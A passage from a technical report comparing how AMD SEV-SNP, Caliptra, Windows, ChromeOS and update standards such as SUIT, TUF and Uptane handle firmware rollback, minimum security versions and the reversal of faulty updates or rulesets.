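This usually makes no difference, because the current and committed values are equal when the server in AMD's example starts and again after every commit. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, likewise describes SNP_COMMIT as updating the reported version to match the installed firmware. The two descriptions conflict only if the hypervisor resets the value during a trial. With number 7 committed and number 8 on trial, the reset value would be 8 according to the general explanation and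 7 according to the description of the command. A value of 8 would break the rule that the key's version never exceeds the committed one, and would make the four-step attack possible again. AMD almost certainly means 7, and the general explanation is probably loosely worded, but an operator or customer who depends on this should test it on a real processor.

Some cloud companies sign reports with a different key, which AMD derives from a secret assigned to the company instead of one unique to the chip. This key also depends on the version, and the firmware deletes the secret behind it whenever ReportedTcb changes. The operator must then get a replacement from AMD for the new version. Otherwise, virtual machines restricted to this key can't get a signed report after the commit.

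### Whether a commit survives a restart

A commit probably does not survive a restart on its own. AMD describes SNP_COMMIT as changing values that the running firmware keeps, and does not mention fuses or other permanent storage. In AMD's example, the server starts with the version in its flash storage and treats that version as committed. If the operator commits to 1.51.21 but leaves 1.51.1 in flash, the next restart would load 1.51.1, unless some other protection prevents it.

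A start-up log in the issue tracker of the software company Red Hat is consistent with this. The server started with version 1.55.17, and Linux replaced that version with 1.55.29 less than four seconds later. The log does not show whether the server had run 1.55.29 before, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Whether the commit survives a restart matters little to a customer who checks the signing key. A restart ends every virtual machine on the server, so the customer has to start a new one and can ask for a new report before sending it any secrets. If the server has gone back to 1.51.1, it can't produce the key for number 8 or compute a file key that depends on number 8. The commit therefore only has to last as long as the virtual machine that relies on it. Game consoles need fuses because their minimum version has to hold through every restart, with nobody outside to check it.

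### What the customer has to demand

AMD sets no deadline for the commit, so a trial can last as long as the server keeps running. An operator could install the fixes customers want but never commit to them, which would leave it able to return to a vulnerable version. The design lets customers see that an update is uncommitted, but this doesn't protect a customer who accepts any report with a valid AMD signature. Customers have to set a minimum version and refuse to send secrets to a server below that version.

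The customer can set a minimum firmware version in the guest policy, a list of conditions attached to a virtual machine when it starts. Nobody can change the policy afterwards, and it moves with the virtual machine to other servers. But the minimum covers only the first two parts of the version number. A policy that requires at least version 1.51 accepts both 1.51.1 and 1.51.21, so the customer has to examine the attestation report to distinguish the two versions in AMD's example.

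*CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024), a draft written at Google, proposes a standard format in which software vendors and others can publish the values that customers should look for. It has separate fields for the installed and the committed firmware because operators can replace firmware on a running server. It also warns against careless comparison of TCB versions. The processor packs the security version numbers into one large number, and on some EPYC processors the microcode comes first and the SNP firmware second. Suppose a customer requires microcode 10 and SNP firmware 8. A server with microcode 11 and SNP firmware 7 has a larger combined number but lacks the required firmware fix, so the customer has to compare each part separately.

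Some fixes take effect only after the firmware carries out a further step, so installing the right version may not be enough. Sampat (2026), in *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, proposed Linux support for a command that shows which fixes are active and can activate the rest. The command is most useful after an update on a running server, where the new firmware has not gone through a full start-up.

The guest policy lets a customer set a minimum version but not a maximum, so a customer who distrusts a new release can't use the policy to stop the operator from installing it under a running virtual machine. The customer can see the new version in the next report and move elsewhere, but only the operator can decide to return to the old one.

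### Faults found after the commit

During a trial the operator can return only to the committed version, 1.51.1, which does not help if that version already contained the fault. If a fault in 1.51.21 appears only after the commit, the operator has to wait for AMD to release a higher version. If the commit does not survive a restart, the operator might be able to return to 1.51.1 by restarting the server with the old firmware, but this would interrupt every customer on it. Reports would then be signed with the key for number 7 again. Customers who require number 8 would refuse the server, while others could use it knowing which version they were getting.

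AMD lets the operator choose how long to try each update on each server. A company with thousands of servers could commit the update quickly on those whose customers demand the latest fix, and continue the trial on the rest. If a fault appeared late, the company could still reverse the update on the servers in the trial.

The trial can also reveal that an update has deliberately removed a feature. In March 2026, Andersen (2026), in *[PATCH 0/5] Revoke supported SEV VM types*, reported that recent firmware no longer supports the older SEV-ES type of virtual machine while SEV-SNP is switched on. An operator whose customers still use SEV-ES could discover this during the trial and return to the previous version. But the operator could not then commit to the new firmware's security fixes unless AMD published them separately from the removal, because the version number covers the whole release.

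Operators of AMD servers choose when to raise the minimum version, and their customers decide whether to trust the result. In Caliptra, an open design for the security section of a chip, whoever signs a release sets the minimum version.

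## Caliptra: keeping the minimum version apart from the running version

Caliptra is an open-source design for a security block that companies can build into data-centre chips. The block checks firmware as the chip starts and can prove to outsiders which firmware is running. For some of that firmware, each release carries two numbers, its own security version number and the lowest number the chip should accept from then on. Only the second number goes into fuses. A maker can therefore publish a new version, leave some older ones usable, and decide later when to rule them out.

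### Who develops Caliptra and which chips contain it

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). They develop it within CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open-source chip design, which published version 1.0 in March 2024 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). Version 2.0 followed in July 2025 and added a subsystem in which a second small processor helps to start and update the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance released the hardware design for version 2.1 that October (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) and announced a conference talk on version 2.2 in August 2026 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

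Bryankel reported broad adoption but named no chips. Microsoft includes Caliptra in the security design of its Azure cloud, according to Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025). Two smaller companies, ASPEED and Axiado, name specific products. ASPEED's AST2700, a chip that monitors and controls servers, uses Caliptra, according to the company's *Server Management*, and the hardware site ServeTheHome has shown the chip on a server module. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-control chips. Neither company's chips are known to have the separate minimum numbers, which depend on the Caliptra subsystem. Version 1.0 lacks that subsystem, and ASPEED does not say which version it uses.

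### Why only the minimum goes into fuses

CHIPS Alliance's 2026 *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* contains the rules for the two numbers. The running version's number is named current_svn, and the minimum is named min_svn.

The fuses hold only min_svn, with one fuse for each increment. If they held the running version's number, every update with a higher number would immediately prevent the chip from returning to a lower one. CHIPS Alliance gives a second reason for keeping the running version out of the fuses, that nobody can learn it by reading them.

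The subsystem's second processor, the MCU, runs the chip maker's own control firmware. Only the MCU's permanent start-up code may burn the minimum version into fuses. It does this before the control firmware runs, either at start-up or in the reset that completes an update, and only if a signed release sets a higher minimum than the fuses already hold. An attacker who takes over the running firmware therefore can't disable the chip by raising the minimum above every existing release, which is the danger MITRE warns of.

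A power cut during burning does no harm. Suppose a release raises the floor from 7 to 10, and the power fails after the first of the three new fuses is burned. The floor is then 8. At the next start, the permanent code finds the floor still below 10 and burns the other two fuses. The power cut cannot lower the floor because no fuse can return to 0.

CHIPS Alliance also recommends keeping three copies of each fuse. The chip counts a step as taken if any of the three reads 1, because a faulty fuse is far more likely to stay at 0 than to change to 1 by itself.

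### A faulty version 10

In the specification's example, a release has current_svn 10 and min_svn 7, so the device runs version 10 and can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. The table continues the example, supposing that version 10 turns out to corrupt data.

| Event | Running version | Floor | Versions the chip accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator installs version 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 and above |
| The operator finds the fault and returns to 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 and above |
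| The maker repairs the fault in version 11, with the minimum still at 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 and above |
| After weeks without trouble, the maker signs a release that sets the minimum to 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 and above |

If version 9 had already contained the fault, the operator could have gone back to version 8 instead. AMD's trial does not allow this, because it permits a return only to the last committed version.

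The last row shows how a maker can give a version a long trial even though the permanent code burns fuses before the new firmware runs. Version 11's code stays the same, and only the minimum in the signed release changes. Espressif's advice to first publish a fix under the old number has a similar effect.

Now suppose the maker is too confident and publishes version 10 with a minimum of 10. The chip burns the fuses at the first start. When the fault appears a week later, the chip refuses versions 7, 8 and 9. CHIPS Alliance warns that such a mistake "cannot be undone" and that recovery requires a new release numbered at or above the minimum.

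To replace a faulty version 10, the maker can sign the working code from version 9 again, preferably as version 11. The maker can later raise the minimum version to 11 and block the faulty code. The chip would also accept the working code if it were numbered 10, but then no minimum version could block the faulty code without blocking the working code too.

The chip rejects an entry whose minimum is higher than its own running number, so a release can't lock itself out through a typing error. The check doesn't catch every error, because two components may share one set of fuses. If one has number 10 and sets the minimum to 10, while the other has number 8, the chip will refuse the second component from then on. CHIPS Alliance requires components that share fuses to agree on the minimum, and leaves verification to the maker's build tools.

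A chip that rejects its stored firmware may still be recoverable. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's main specification, describes how a management controller elsewhere in the server can send firmware to the chip at start-up. Once somebody has written and signed a newer release, a data centre may be able to supply it over the server's own wiring, whereas the owner of an Xbox 360 that would not start had to send it in.

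### Where the floor follows the running version

The specification introduces the separation as a general rule, but it applies to only some of the firmware.

| Part of the firmware | What sets the floor | Where the operator can return after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | the number of the running firmware | a release with the same number |
| The main manifest and the control firmware | the number of the main manifest | a release with the same number |
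| The component list | a minimum chosen in the list | any version from that minimum up |
| Other components with their own entry and fuses | a minimum chosen in the entry | any version from that minimum up, if the main manifest allows it |

The main manifest is a signed list of digests for up to 127 images. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, it has a single security version number. The component list, a separate and optional table inside the control firmware, gives a running version number and a minimum version number for each component.

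For the first two rows, the fuses are automatically updated to match the number. If Caliptra's own firmware has number 5 and the chip authenticates a release with number 6, the minimum version rises to 6 before anyone knows whether the new release works. OpenPRoT, another open-source project for security blocks of this kind, has moved away from this order with a code change, *orchestrator/sm*, that raises the minimum only after the new version has started and proved healthy.

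The project's main specification nevertheless describes the ability to return to earlier firmware as critical for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. With Caliptra's own firmware, they can do this only if successive releases share a security version number. The maker has to decide whether to keep the same number before it publishes a release, when it knows least about that release's faults.

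The main manifest can also block a return to an older version that a component's own floor would allow. Suppose version 9 of a component came with main manifest 20, and version 10 with main manifest 21. The manifest's floor rises to 21 at the first start. The component's floor is still 7, but the chip refuses manifest 20, which lists version 9. To go back, the operator needs a manifest numbered 21 or higher that lists the digest of version 9, and control firmware whose component list gives the matching number.

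A maker can avoid this by keeping the manifest number at 20 for both releases. Otherwise someone has to sign a new manifest, which amounts to a re-release. That person may be the operator, since the chip's owner signs the list of digests and the maker's signature on it is optional. An owner may therefore be able to restore an old component without waiting for the maker.

### Where to put a ruleset

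The subsystem can load configuration data as well as firmware, so a chip maker could deliver a ruleset inside the control firmware or as a component with its own entry, though CHIPS Alliance does not discuss rulesets.

A ruleset inside the control firmware would share the main manifest's number. If ruleset 6 came with a higher number than ruleset 5, users could not return to 5, even if 6 forbade something by mistake. If both had the same number, users could return to 5, but the maker could block either ruleset only by raising the number in a later release. Until then, users could still run a ruleset that had been loosened by mistake.

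A ruleset is better placed in its own entry, because the maker can then wait to raise the minimum until it knows whether ruleset 6 is too strict or too permissive.

The maker would have to plan for this early, because the table that assigns components to fuses is partly in the chip's permanent code. A ruleset that the designers did not foresee can't get its own minimum version later. If a component is missing from the table, the chip only logs a warning and skips the separate check. The ruleset also needs its own fuses, or an urgent security fix to another component could end the trial of a new rule.

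If the control firmware contains no component list, the chip skips all the separate checks. After the maker introduces the list, an attacker could therefore reinstall older control firmware that lacks it, provided that firmware's manifest number is still high enough. The maker can prevent this by raising the main manifest's number once, when introducing the list, and leaving it unchanged while trying out new rules.

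### What the open window costs

An attacker can also try to return the chip to any older version that the floor still allows. CHIPS Alliance considers an attacker who controls the source of the chip's firmware, such as its flash storage or a network server. If the floor is 7 and version 10 is running, that attacker can try to bring back 7, 8 or 9.

How bad this is depends on why the maker raises the security version number. If it does so only to fix security holes, as Ban recommends, versions 7, 8 and 9 each lack at least one fix that version 10 has, so every version in the window has a known hole. For a ruleset, the window contains every looser set of rules since number 7. Unlike Apple's list, the floor cannot exclude a dangerous version 8 while keeping a harmless version 7.

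Outsiders can at least see how far back a chip could go with Caliptra's own firmware, because its certificates, like AMD's reports, give both the fuse number and the running number. Caliptra also keeps a record of the firmware it has run since the power came on. It starts from a value *m₀*, and for each version that it loads it computes a new value from the last one and the version's digest:

*m₁ = H(m₀, A)*, *m₂ = H(m₁, B)*, *m₃ = H(m₂, A)*

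*H* is a one-way function, A is the original firmware and B is a faulty update. After returning to A, the chip runs the same firmware as a chip that never ran B, but its record is *m₃* instead of *m₁*. A customer who receives the record and a log of the updates can repeat the calculation and see that B ran. This matters if B had a security hole, because an attacker could have used the hole to leave something behind on the chip. Even malicious code in B could not have erased B's entry from the record. However, the record resets when the chip loses power, so it does not show what ran before that.

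The same history can make stored secrets unreadable after a return to an earlier version. Some of Caliptra's keys depend on the sequence of updates to the chip's components since power-on, and another security chip may release a secret only to the right key. A secret tied to the history "A" stays locked while the history is "A, B, A". A full restart into A makes it readable again, but then a secret saved while B was running becomes unreadable. CHIPS Alliance provides a way to calculate the next key in advance, so the operator can move secrets to that key before the restart. On AMD's processors, older file keys remain available without this step.

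### Running out of fuses

Makers can raise the minimum version of Caliptra's own firmware many times. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for the block's start-up code, provides 128 bits for this minimum. The main specification requires room for at least 64 increases, which makers are expected to use sparingly.

The components have fewer steps. Each set of fuses takes up four bytes, or 32 bits, which is enough for 32 steps without copies but only ten with the recommended three copies of each bit. The sample configuration in the anti-rollback specification has eight steps, too few to reach version 10, which the specification uses as an example.

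A maker can run out of numbers without ever raising the floor, because the chip rejects any component whose running number exceeds the available steps. CHIPS Alliance considers exhaustion rare because the running number can rise while the floor stays the same, but a maker who gave a ruleset a new number every month would still use up ten steps in ten months. After that, the maker could still publish new rulesets under the highest number, but could no longer use the floor to block a faulty one.

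The number of steps used depends on how high the floor is, not on how often it rises. In the example, moving it from 7 to 11 uses four fuses at once. Where the floor follows the running version, a main manifest numbered 100 instead of 10 through a typing error would use up most of its 128 steps at the next start. A separate fuse setting limits the manifest number the chip will allow, which could prevent this if the maker has set the limit low enough.

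### Switching the protection off, and selling the chip

Burning another fuse turns off anti-rollback protection, so the chip accepts older versions again and stops raising its minimum versions. CHIPS Alliance's anti-rollback specification forbids makers from ever burning this fuse on chips in ordinary use and allows it only on chips for development or manufacturing. The main specification is less strict and lets a vendor burn it where a separate security chip in the server provides the protection instead.

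In principle, blowing this fuse could recover a chip after someone raises its minimum version by mistake. But nobody can restore the fuse, so the chip could then run any older release with a valid signature for the rest of its life. An operator who could wait for a new release would do better to wait. Customers can detect such a chip because the state of the fuse affects its certificates.

Selling a chip does not reset its floor. A company that buys used servers with a floor of 10 can't install version 9, even if it has tested its own systems only with that version. If it signs its own manifests and numbers them from 1, it has to renumber them to start at the seller's floor or above. It can also raise the floor only by the steps that the seller left unused. The advantage is that the chip still rejects the vulnerable versions that the seller ruled out.

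## Windows and ChromeOS: reversing changes on managed computers

With Caliptra, whoever signs a release decides how far a chip can roll back. In companies and schools, an administrator has some of that control and may manage thousands of computers. If an update breaks something on all of them, the administrator needs to be able to reverse it remotely. Microsoft lets administrators switch off a single faulty change without removing the rest of the update. Google lets them return Chromebooks, the laptops that run its ChromeOS operating system, to an entire earlier release, and it keeps the minimum allowed version low enough to make this possible.

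### Known Issue Rollback

Each monthly Windows update combines security fixes with many other changes. According to Microsoft's *Known Issue Rollback*, if one of these changes caused trouble, administrators used to have to remove the whole update, skip it, or keep it and wait for a repair. Removing or skipping it also meant going without that month's security fixes.

Known Issue Rollback, which Microsoft completed in 2020, reverses one change at a time. Vernon (2021), in *Known Issue Rollback*, a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators, explains the steps:

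1. A programmer who fixes a bug leaves the old code in place and adds the new code beside it.
2. When Windows reaches that point in the program, it checks a setting to decide which code to run. Normally it runs the new code.
3. If the new code causes a serious problem, Microsoft publishes a different setting for that one fix.
4. Private PCs receive the setting through Windows Update. On PCs that an organisation manages, the administrator downloads a policy file from Microsoft and applies it.
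5. After a restart, Windows runs the old code again, and the rest of the update stays in force.

The PC returns to the old behaviour within the newest release and never installs an older version, so a minimum-version floor would not block the reversal. It also means that an outsider cannot tell from the version number which code a PC is running. Microsoft can tell only for PCs whose owners have agreed to send it diagnostic data.

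The switch is also more precise than Apple's removable patches, which an owner can only remove all together, security fixes included.

In April 2020 an update to Windows 10 contained a faulty fix for the Microsoft Store, where people buy programs and games. Windows stopped recognising the licences for some game add-ons, and the games would not run. Vernon gives the dates:

- On 27 April, when about 110,000 PCs had the update, Microsoft's staff noticed around a dozen posts on social media that described the same problem.
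- On 29 April, with 170,000 PCs updated, Microsoft identified the faulty change and decided that evening to reverse it.
- By 6 p.m. on 30 April, 145 million PCs had the new setting.
- By 3 May, 236 million had it.

Nearly all of these PCs therefore received the reversal before they installed the faulty update. Windows had started normally, but its licence check refused people who had paid, so a start-up test like Android's would have passed the update. Microsoft relied on customer complaints and was lucky that they came while few PCs had the update. Vernon was introducing a new feature and naturally chose a case in which it worked well.

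Microsoft still uses Known Issue Rollback. Microsoft's *Resolved issues*, a list of faults in Windows 11, records that some PCs could not install the security update of 12 May 2026 because the small part of the disk that holds the start-up files had too little free space. Microsoft opened the case on 15 May, offered Known Issue Rollback as one workaround, and published a repaired update on 26 May. For several other faults in 2026, the list gives only a new update as the repair. After the update of 13 January, for example, some people could not sign in to remote computers, and Microsoft published an extra update four days later.

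Vernon expected Microsoft to repair the new code and end each reversal within a few months, but some reversals last longer. An August 2025 update hid the password icon on the sign-in screen of some PCs. Five months later, Microsoft's *January 24, 2026—KB5078127* (2026) still listed the fault, with Known Issue Rollback as the remedy.

### Security fixes

Microsoft leaves security fixes out of this system because, according to Vernon, the old code is usually easier to exploit. If a PC kept the old code beside a security fix, an attacker who could change the setting could reopen the hole without installing anything. Microsoft's *New resource on Known Issue Rollback (KIR) for Windows update management* (2025), a November notice to administrators, again described the method as one for non-security updates, and Microsoft states in its current documentation that security fixes do not use it.

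Microsoft made at least one exception, two months before that notice. The update of 12 August 2025 fixed a security flaw in Windows Installer, the part of Windows that installs and repairs programs. The flaw let someone with an ordinary account gain more rights than they should have. After the update, Windows required an administrator's password before it repaired a program. But some programs start such a repair automatically when a new user opens them, so staff without an administrator's password were prompted for one when they opened AutoCAD, a widely used technical drawing program. Office 2010 failed with an error message.

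According to BornCity's *Microsoft confirms UAC issue in Windows after August 2025 update* (2025), Microsoft confirmed the problem on 3 September and offered administrators a Known Issue Rollback policy, which they had to request from its support service for businesses. Restoring the old behaviour presumably reopened the security hole on PCs where the policy was applied. The risk was limited because an attacker would already have needed an account on the PC. Having to request the policy probably also reduced the number of organisations that used it.

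Microsoft then changed the rule itself, according to its *Unexpected UAC prompts when running MSI repair operations* (2025). From September, Windows asked for the password only if the program's installation file contained a step that needs an administrator's rights. From 28 October, it asked only if the repair would carry out such a step, which solved the problem for AutoCAD. Administrators can also exempt individual programs, though Microsoft warns that those programs lose the protection.

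This fix was more like changing a ruleset than repairing a bug, because restoring the old rule would have helped attackers as well as legitimate users. Microsoft took eleven weeks to arrive at a narrower rule that helped only the legitimate users.

In October 2025, Microsoft made a security change that deliberately stopped some smart cards from working with older programs. Administrators could restore the old behaviour with a setting that Microsoft planned to remove in April 2026, so the makers of those programs had about six months to adapt. A deadline like this keeps a temporary exception from becoming a permanent vulnerability, but Microsoft has to choose the date before it knows how long everyone will need.

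### Blocking old Windows files

In 2024, researcher Alon Leviev showed that an attacker with administrator rights could return parts of Windows on a fully updated PC to older versions with known security flaws, according to SecurityWeek. These included files for virtualisation-based security (VBS), which keeps some of Windows and its secrets in a separate area of memory that even an administrator should not be able to read. With the old files in place, an attacker might be able to read those secrets.

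Microsoft could not immediately block every old file. It said in its advisory, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft posts guidance for CVE-2024-21302 VBS flaw that downgrades modern Windows PCs*, that there were so many files that blocking them required rigorous testing to avoid breaking other things. In August 2024 it instead gave administrators a policy they could apply themselves. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024), also known as KB5042562, describes how the policy works and what can go wrong.

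The policy makes Windows refuse outdated VBS files. Windows also records the policy in the UEFI firmware, the software that starts the PC, so that an attacker cannot simply delete it. If the policy file later disappears, or someone replaces it with an older one, Windows will not start.

The same lock can stop a PC from starting after an administrator restores it. Suppose the administrator applies the policy in March, then restores a February backup in April because a program has stopped working. The backup does not contain the policy, so the PC does not start. Microsoft warns that the PC shows no error message and tries the next disk or device it could start from, which may leave it restarting repeatedly. Uninstalling Windows updates or using a restore point can have the same result, and reformatting the disk does not remove the lock. Recovery disks and servers that start PCs over a network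 also need the latest updates, or they may fail.

Unlike a blown fuse, the lock can be undone. An administrator can turn off Secure Boot, the firmware's check on start-up software, then remove the policy and turn Secure Boot on again. This requires opening the firmware menu, which is quick on one PC but a lot of work on several thousand that no longer start.

These consequences are a good reason to leave the decision to administrators, who know which backups and recovery disks they depend on. Microsoft tells them to test the policy thoroughly first, but it made testing harder in July 2025 by discontinuing an audit mode that let them see what the policy would block before they enforced it. In December 2025 it replaced the published commands for applying the policy because the earlier ones had not worked correctly.

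In 2025 Microsoft added a milder policy that is on by default and now comes with all supported versions of Windows 10 and 11. It blocks outdated VBS files while the PC is running, but Windows does not record the policy in the firmware, so the PC still starts after someone uninstalls an update. On its own, the policy would not stop an attacker from returning both it and the files to an older version and restarting the PC.

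Windows 11 version 24H2 and some server versions therefore tie the encryption keys for VBS data to the version of the policy. If someone rolls back both the policy and the files, the PC starts but can't unlock the data. AMD's server processors tie keys to versions in a similar way.

Microsoft lets a user go back by one update and still unlock the data, unless the administrator has applied the stricter policy. An attacker can presumably do the same, but this reopens only the holes that the latest update closed. A PC also records the policy version each time it starts, and Microsoft's attestation services do not certify the PC as healthy if that version is too low.

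### Returning Chromebooks to an earlier release

ChromeOS has no switch for single changes. An administrator who wants to undo one has to put back an entire earlier release. Google's *Roll back ChromeOS to a previous version* allows a return to any of the three releases before the current one. Google publishes a full release about every four weeks, as Google's *Manage updates on ChromeOS devices* explains, so the last release before a fault remains available for about twelve weeks after the faulty one comes out. (From ChromeOS 154, the release number rises by two each time, so three releases before 160 is 154.)

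Chromebooks normally block a return to vulnerable releases by setting a minimum version for the key with which Google signs the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google raises the key's version to rule those releases out. In *Downgrade ChromeOS on a Chromebook*, a discussion among ChromeOS developers, Frysinger (2019) gave the example of releases that let someone get round forced re-enrolment, which makes a wiped Chromebook rejoin the organisation that manages it. A pupil could use such a release to escape the school's rules, so the attacker may be the device's everyday user.

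To keep earlier releases usable, Google put a ceiling on the floor. Kavanagh (2018), in *Prevent kernel key rollforward during recovery*, a change to the ChromeOS installer, describes the setting, called kernel_max_rollforward. Its effect amounts to this formula:

*new floor = max(old floor, min(running version, ceiling))*

The update software sets the ceiling to the key version of the earliest release that the administrator may return to. For example, if that release has key version 6, the current release has 8, and the floor so far is 5, the software sets the ceiling to 6.

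| State of the Chromebook | Ceiling | New floor | Would it accept version 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, or managed with rollback disabled | none | 8 | no |
| Managed, with rollback allowed | 6 | 6 | yes |
| During recovery, before it knows its policy | 0 | 5 | yes |

The last row covers a Chromebook during a system reinstall, before it has determined whether an organisation manages it. If it raised the floor to 8 at that point, a later policy that allowed rollback would come too late. The same can presumably happen to a Chromebook that someone used privately before a school took it over.

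Caliptra's minimum comes from the maker's signed release, but a Chromebook's depends on the administrator's policy, so two identical laptops running the same release can have different minimums. As new releases appear, the upper limit rises and the minimum follows a few releases behind. The default distance was four releases in 2018, and Frysinger gave the same number in 2019.

### Why the Chromebook is wiped

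Going back deletes everything stored on the Chromebook, including each user's downloads. Chromium OS's *OOBE Config Save and Restore Utilities*, documentation from the open-source project behind ChromeOS, sets out the sequence:

1. The administrator chooses an earlier release and allows rollback.
2. At its next check for updates, the Chromebook tells Google's server that rollback is allowed. If the server has a suitable copy of the release, the Chromebook downloads and installs it.
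3. As it shuts down, the Chromebook encrypts its network settings and saves them.
4. It starts the earlier release, deletes the local data and restarts.
5. It restores the network settings, so that it can go online and rejoin the organisation.

There are two likely reasons for the wipe. An earlier release may be unable to read files and settings that a later one has written. AMD's firmware can convert its records back, but this is much harder for an operating system with many programs. Wiping also keeps previous users' files from anyone who exploits a security hole in the earlier release.

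ChromeOS keeps the network settings through the wipe because a laptop without a connection would need someone to set it up by hand. Google excludes some mobile networks and networks that identify devices by certificate, and on older models a power cut after the wipe can destroy the key to the saved settings. A newer version of the Chromebook's firmware, which has its own rollback protection, can also block the return to an earlier version of ChromeOS, and Google admits that administrators can't easily tell which devices this affects.

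When an administrator rolls back a Chromebook, its users lose the files stored on it. Google notes that some users put off restarting for this reason, and it lets administrators force a restart. The loss is smaller than it would be on most computers, because many Chromebook users keep their work in Google's online storage. It still discourages administrators from using rollback for small faults, whereas Microsoft's switch only requires users to restart.

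### Who bears the risk

Known Issue Rollback exposes users to very little risk. Affected users get back a bug they had before, and attackers gain nothing if Microsoft was right that the bug was harmless. If a programmer fixed a security hole without recognising it as one, the old code would still be on every PC.

On managed Chromebooks, the minimum version the device accepts stays low even if the administrator never rolls anything back. Frysinger wrote that older recovery images might work, although Google did not officially support this for very old versions, so someone with access to the device may be able to install an earlier release without the administrator's help. The organisation can recover from a bad release, while its staff or pupils bear most of the risk from the old security holes. Owners of private Chromebooks don't carry this risk, but they have no supported way to return to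 an earlier release.

Google sometimes limits the danger by blocking particular releases on managed devices too. An organisation that wants no gap in rollback protection can ask Google's support staff to keep it on permanently, but Google warns that the organisation may then be unable to roll back an update that causes an outage. Administrators who apply Microsoft's stricter VBS policy accept a similar risk. In both cases, administrators have to decide before they know what a faulty update will break.

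## Update standards: issuing old content under a new number

Google keeps earlier releases available on managed Chromebooks by keeping their minimum allowed version low, which also leaves those releases available to attackers. This conflict eases if the number that must increase is attached to the install instruction instead of the software or rules. The maker can then return devices to old content by signing a new instruction with a higher number, while the devices still reject every old instruction.

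Several update standards use this method. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for protecting the servers from which computers fetch software, and Uptane adapts it to cars and other ground vehicles. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has designed Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) for small connected devices.

### Numbering the instruction

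SUIT calls the signed instruction a manifest. According to *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), a manifest can protect configuration data as well as firmware, so a maker could use one for a ruleset. The manifest identifies the content by its digest, specifies which devices should install it and carries a sequence number. The device stores the number of the latest manifest it has accepted and refuses any manifest with a lower number.

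Suppose ruleset A works well, and ruleset B, which replaces it, turns out to be faulty:

| The device receives | Number stored before | What the device does | Ruleset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 40: install A | 39 | accepts it and stores 40 | A |
| Instruction 41: install B | 40 | accepts it and stores 41 | B |
| Instruction 42: install A | 41 | accepts it and stores 42 | A |
| An old copy of instruction 40 | 42 | refuses it | A |
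| An old copy of instruction 41 | 42 | refuses it | A |

Instructions 40 and 42 both specify ruleset A, but only 42 is evidence that the maker wants devices to run A now. Refusing 40 makes no difference while the device is running A. Once the maker has issued instruction 43 for a corrected ruleset C, refusing 40 prevents an attacker from using it to bring A back.

A minimum version for the content could not have blocked B while still allowing the older A. With numbered instructions, the device returns to A and refuses instruction 41 from then on, as the maker needs if B was too permissive.

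This method doesn't require anyone to lower a number or reverse a fuse, and each reversion requires a new decision by someone who holds the signing key. Ruleset A stays identical bit for bit, so earlier test results still apply and outsiders can recognise it by the same digest. If the device has kept a copy of A, the maker only has to send the short instruction.

### What the specifications allow

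None of the SUIT documents treats a deliberate reversion as a special case. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz explain in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* that the sequence number prevents malicious actors from "reverting a firmware update against the policies of the relevant authority". A reversion that follows those policies is therefore legitimate.

Authority over updates may lie with someone other than the maker. In the information model, Moran and colleagues list as a threat the ability of anyone other than the owner, or an operator working for the owner, to change a device's behaviour without approval. In their example, a maker's update removes a feature for which the owner bought the device, and a safety system may depend on that feature. Their remedy is to let a device require signatures from several parties, such as the maker and the operator.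 The operator can then block a faulty update if it notices the fault in time. But if it has already approved the update, it needs both the maker's signature and its own to reverse it.

*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into an exact format. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved an earlier draft as a proposed standard. In September 2026 the current draft, number 37, was still waiting for publication because a document it refers to was not ready, according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*.

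The format has commands to fetch, copy, check and run content, but none to revert to an earlier version. The device processes a reversion as an ordinary update that contains old content. Attackers therefore have no special route to exploit, but nothing marks the update as a reversion unless the maker mentions it in the description for human readers.

A device may also return to an older version without a new signature when the latest instruction fails, such as when the new program crashes. In the format specification, Moran and colleagues let the device try the next most recent instruction, though they warn that this "may not be appropriate for all applications". The device must presumably wait to store number 41 until it has confirmed that B works, because otherwise it would have to refuse 40. An attacker who can make the new version fail might also force the device back to the old one.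 A wrong rule causes no crash, so the maker would still have to issue instruction 42.

### How TUF and Uptane divide the work

TUF spreads the instruction over several signed files, each with its own number:

- The targets file lists the available content with its digests.
- The snapshot file lists the current number of every targets file.
- The timestamp file, which the server renews often, identifies the current snapshot.
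- The root file lists the keys that may sign each kind of file.

The content needs no number of its own. To bring back ruleset A, the maker signs targets file 42, which lists A in place of B, and then signs a new snapshot and timestamp. A computer that has received these files rejects any with lower numbers.

Uptane uses two repositories. One holds the images that suppliers have signed, and the other, called the Director, specifies which of them each vehicle should install. A car computer that does the full check installs an image only if both repositories list it. If an update to one model's brake software is faulty, the car maker can change the Director's instruction for that model back to the old image. The supplier doesn't have to sign anything as long as the first repository still lists that image.

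An attacker who takes over the Director could also use this convenience to send cars back to vulnerable images. Uptane therefore lets suppliers add a release counter to each image's entry, and the car compares it with the previous counter. If a supplier uses the counter, a car will accept an old image only after the supplier lists it again with a high enough count, so neither the car maker nor the attacker can undo an update alone.

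### What a reversion requires

Someone must be available to sign the reissued content. In the information model, Moran and colleagues recommend keeping signing keys out of reach of any networked device, for example on a computer that is never connected to a network. This makes the keys harder to steal, but in an emergency the right people have to get to that computer. If a device requires several signatures, the update must wait for the slowest signer, which would matter most for AI chips whose rules several states must approve.

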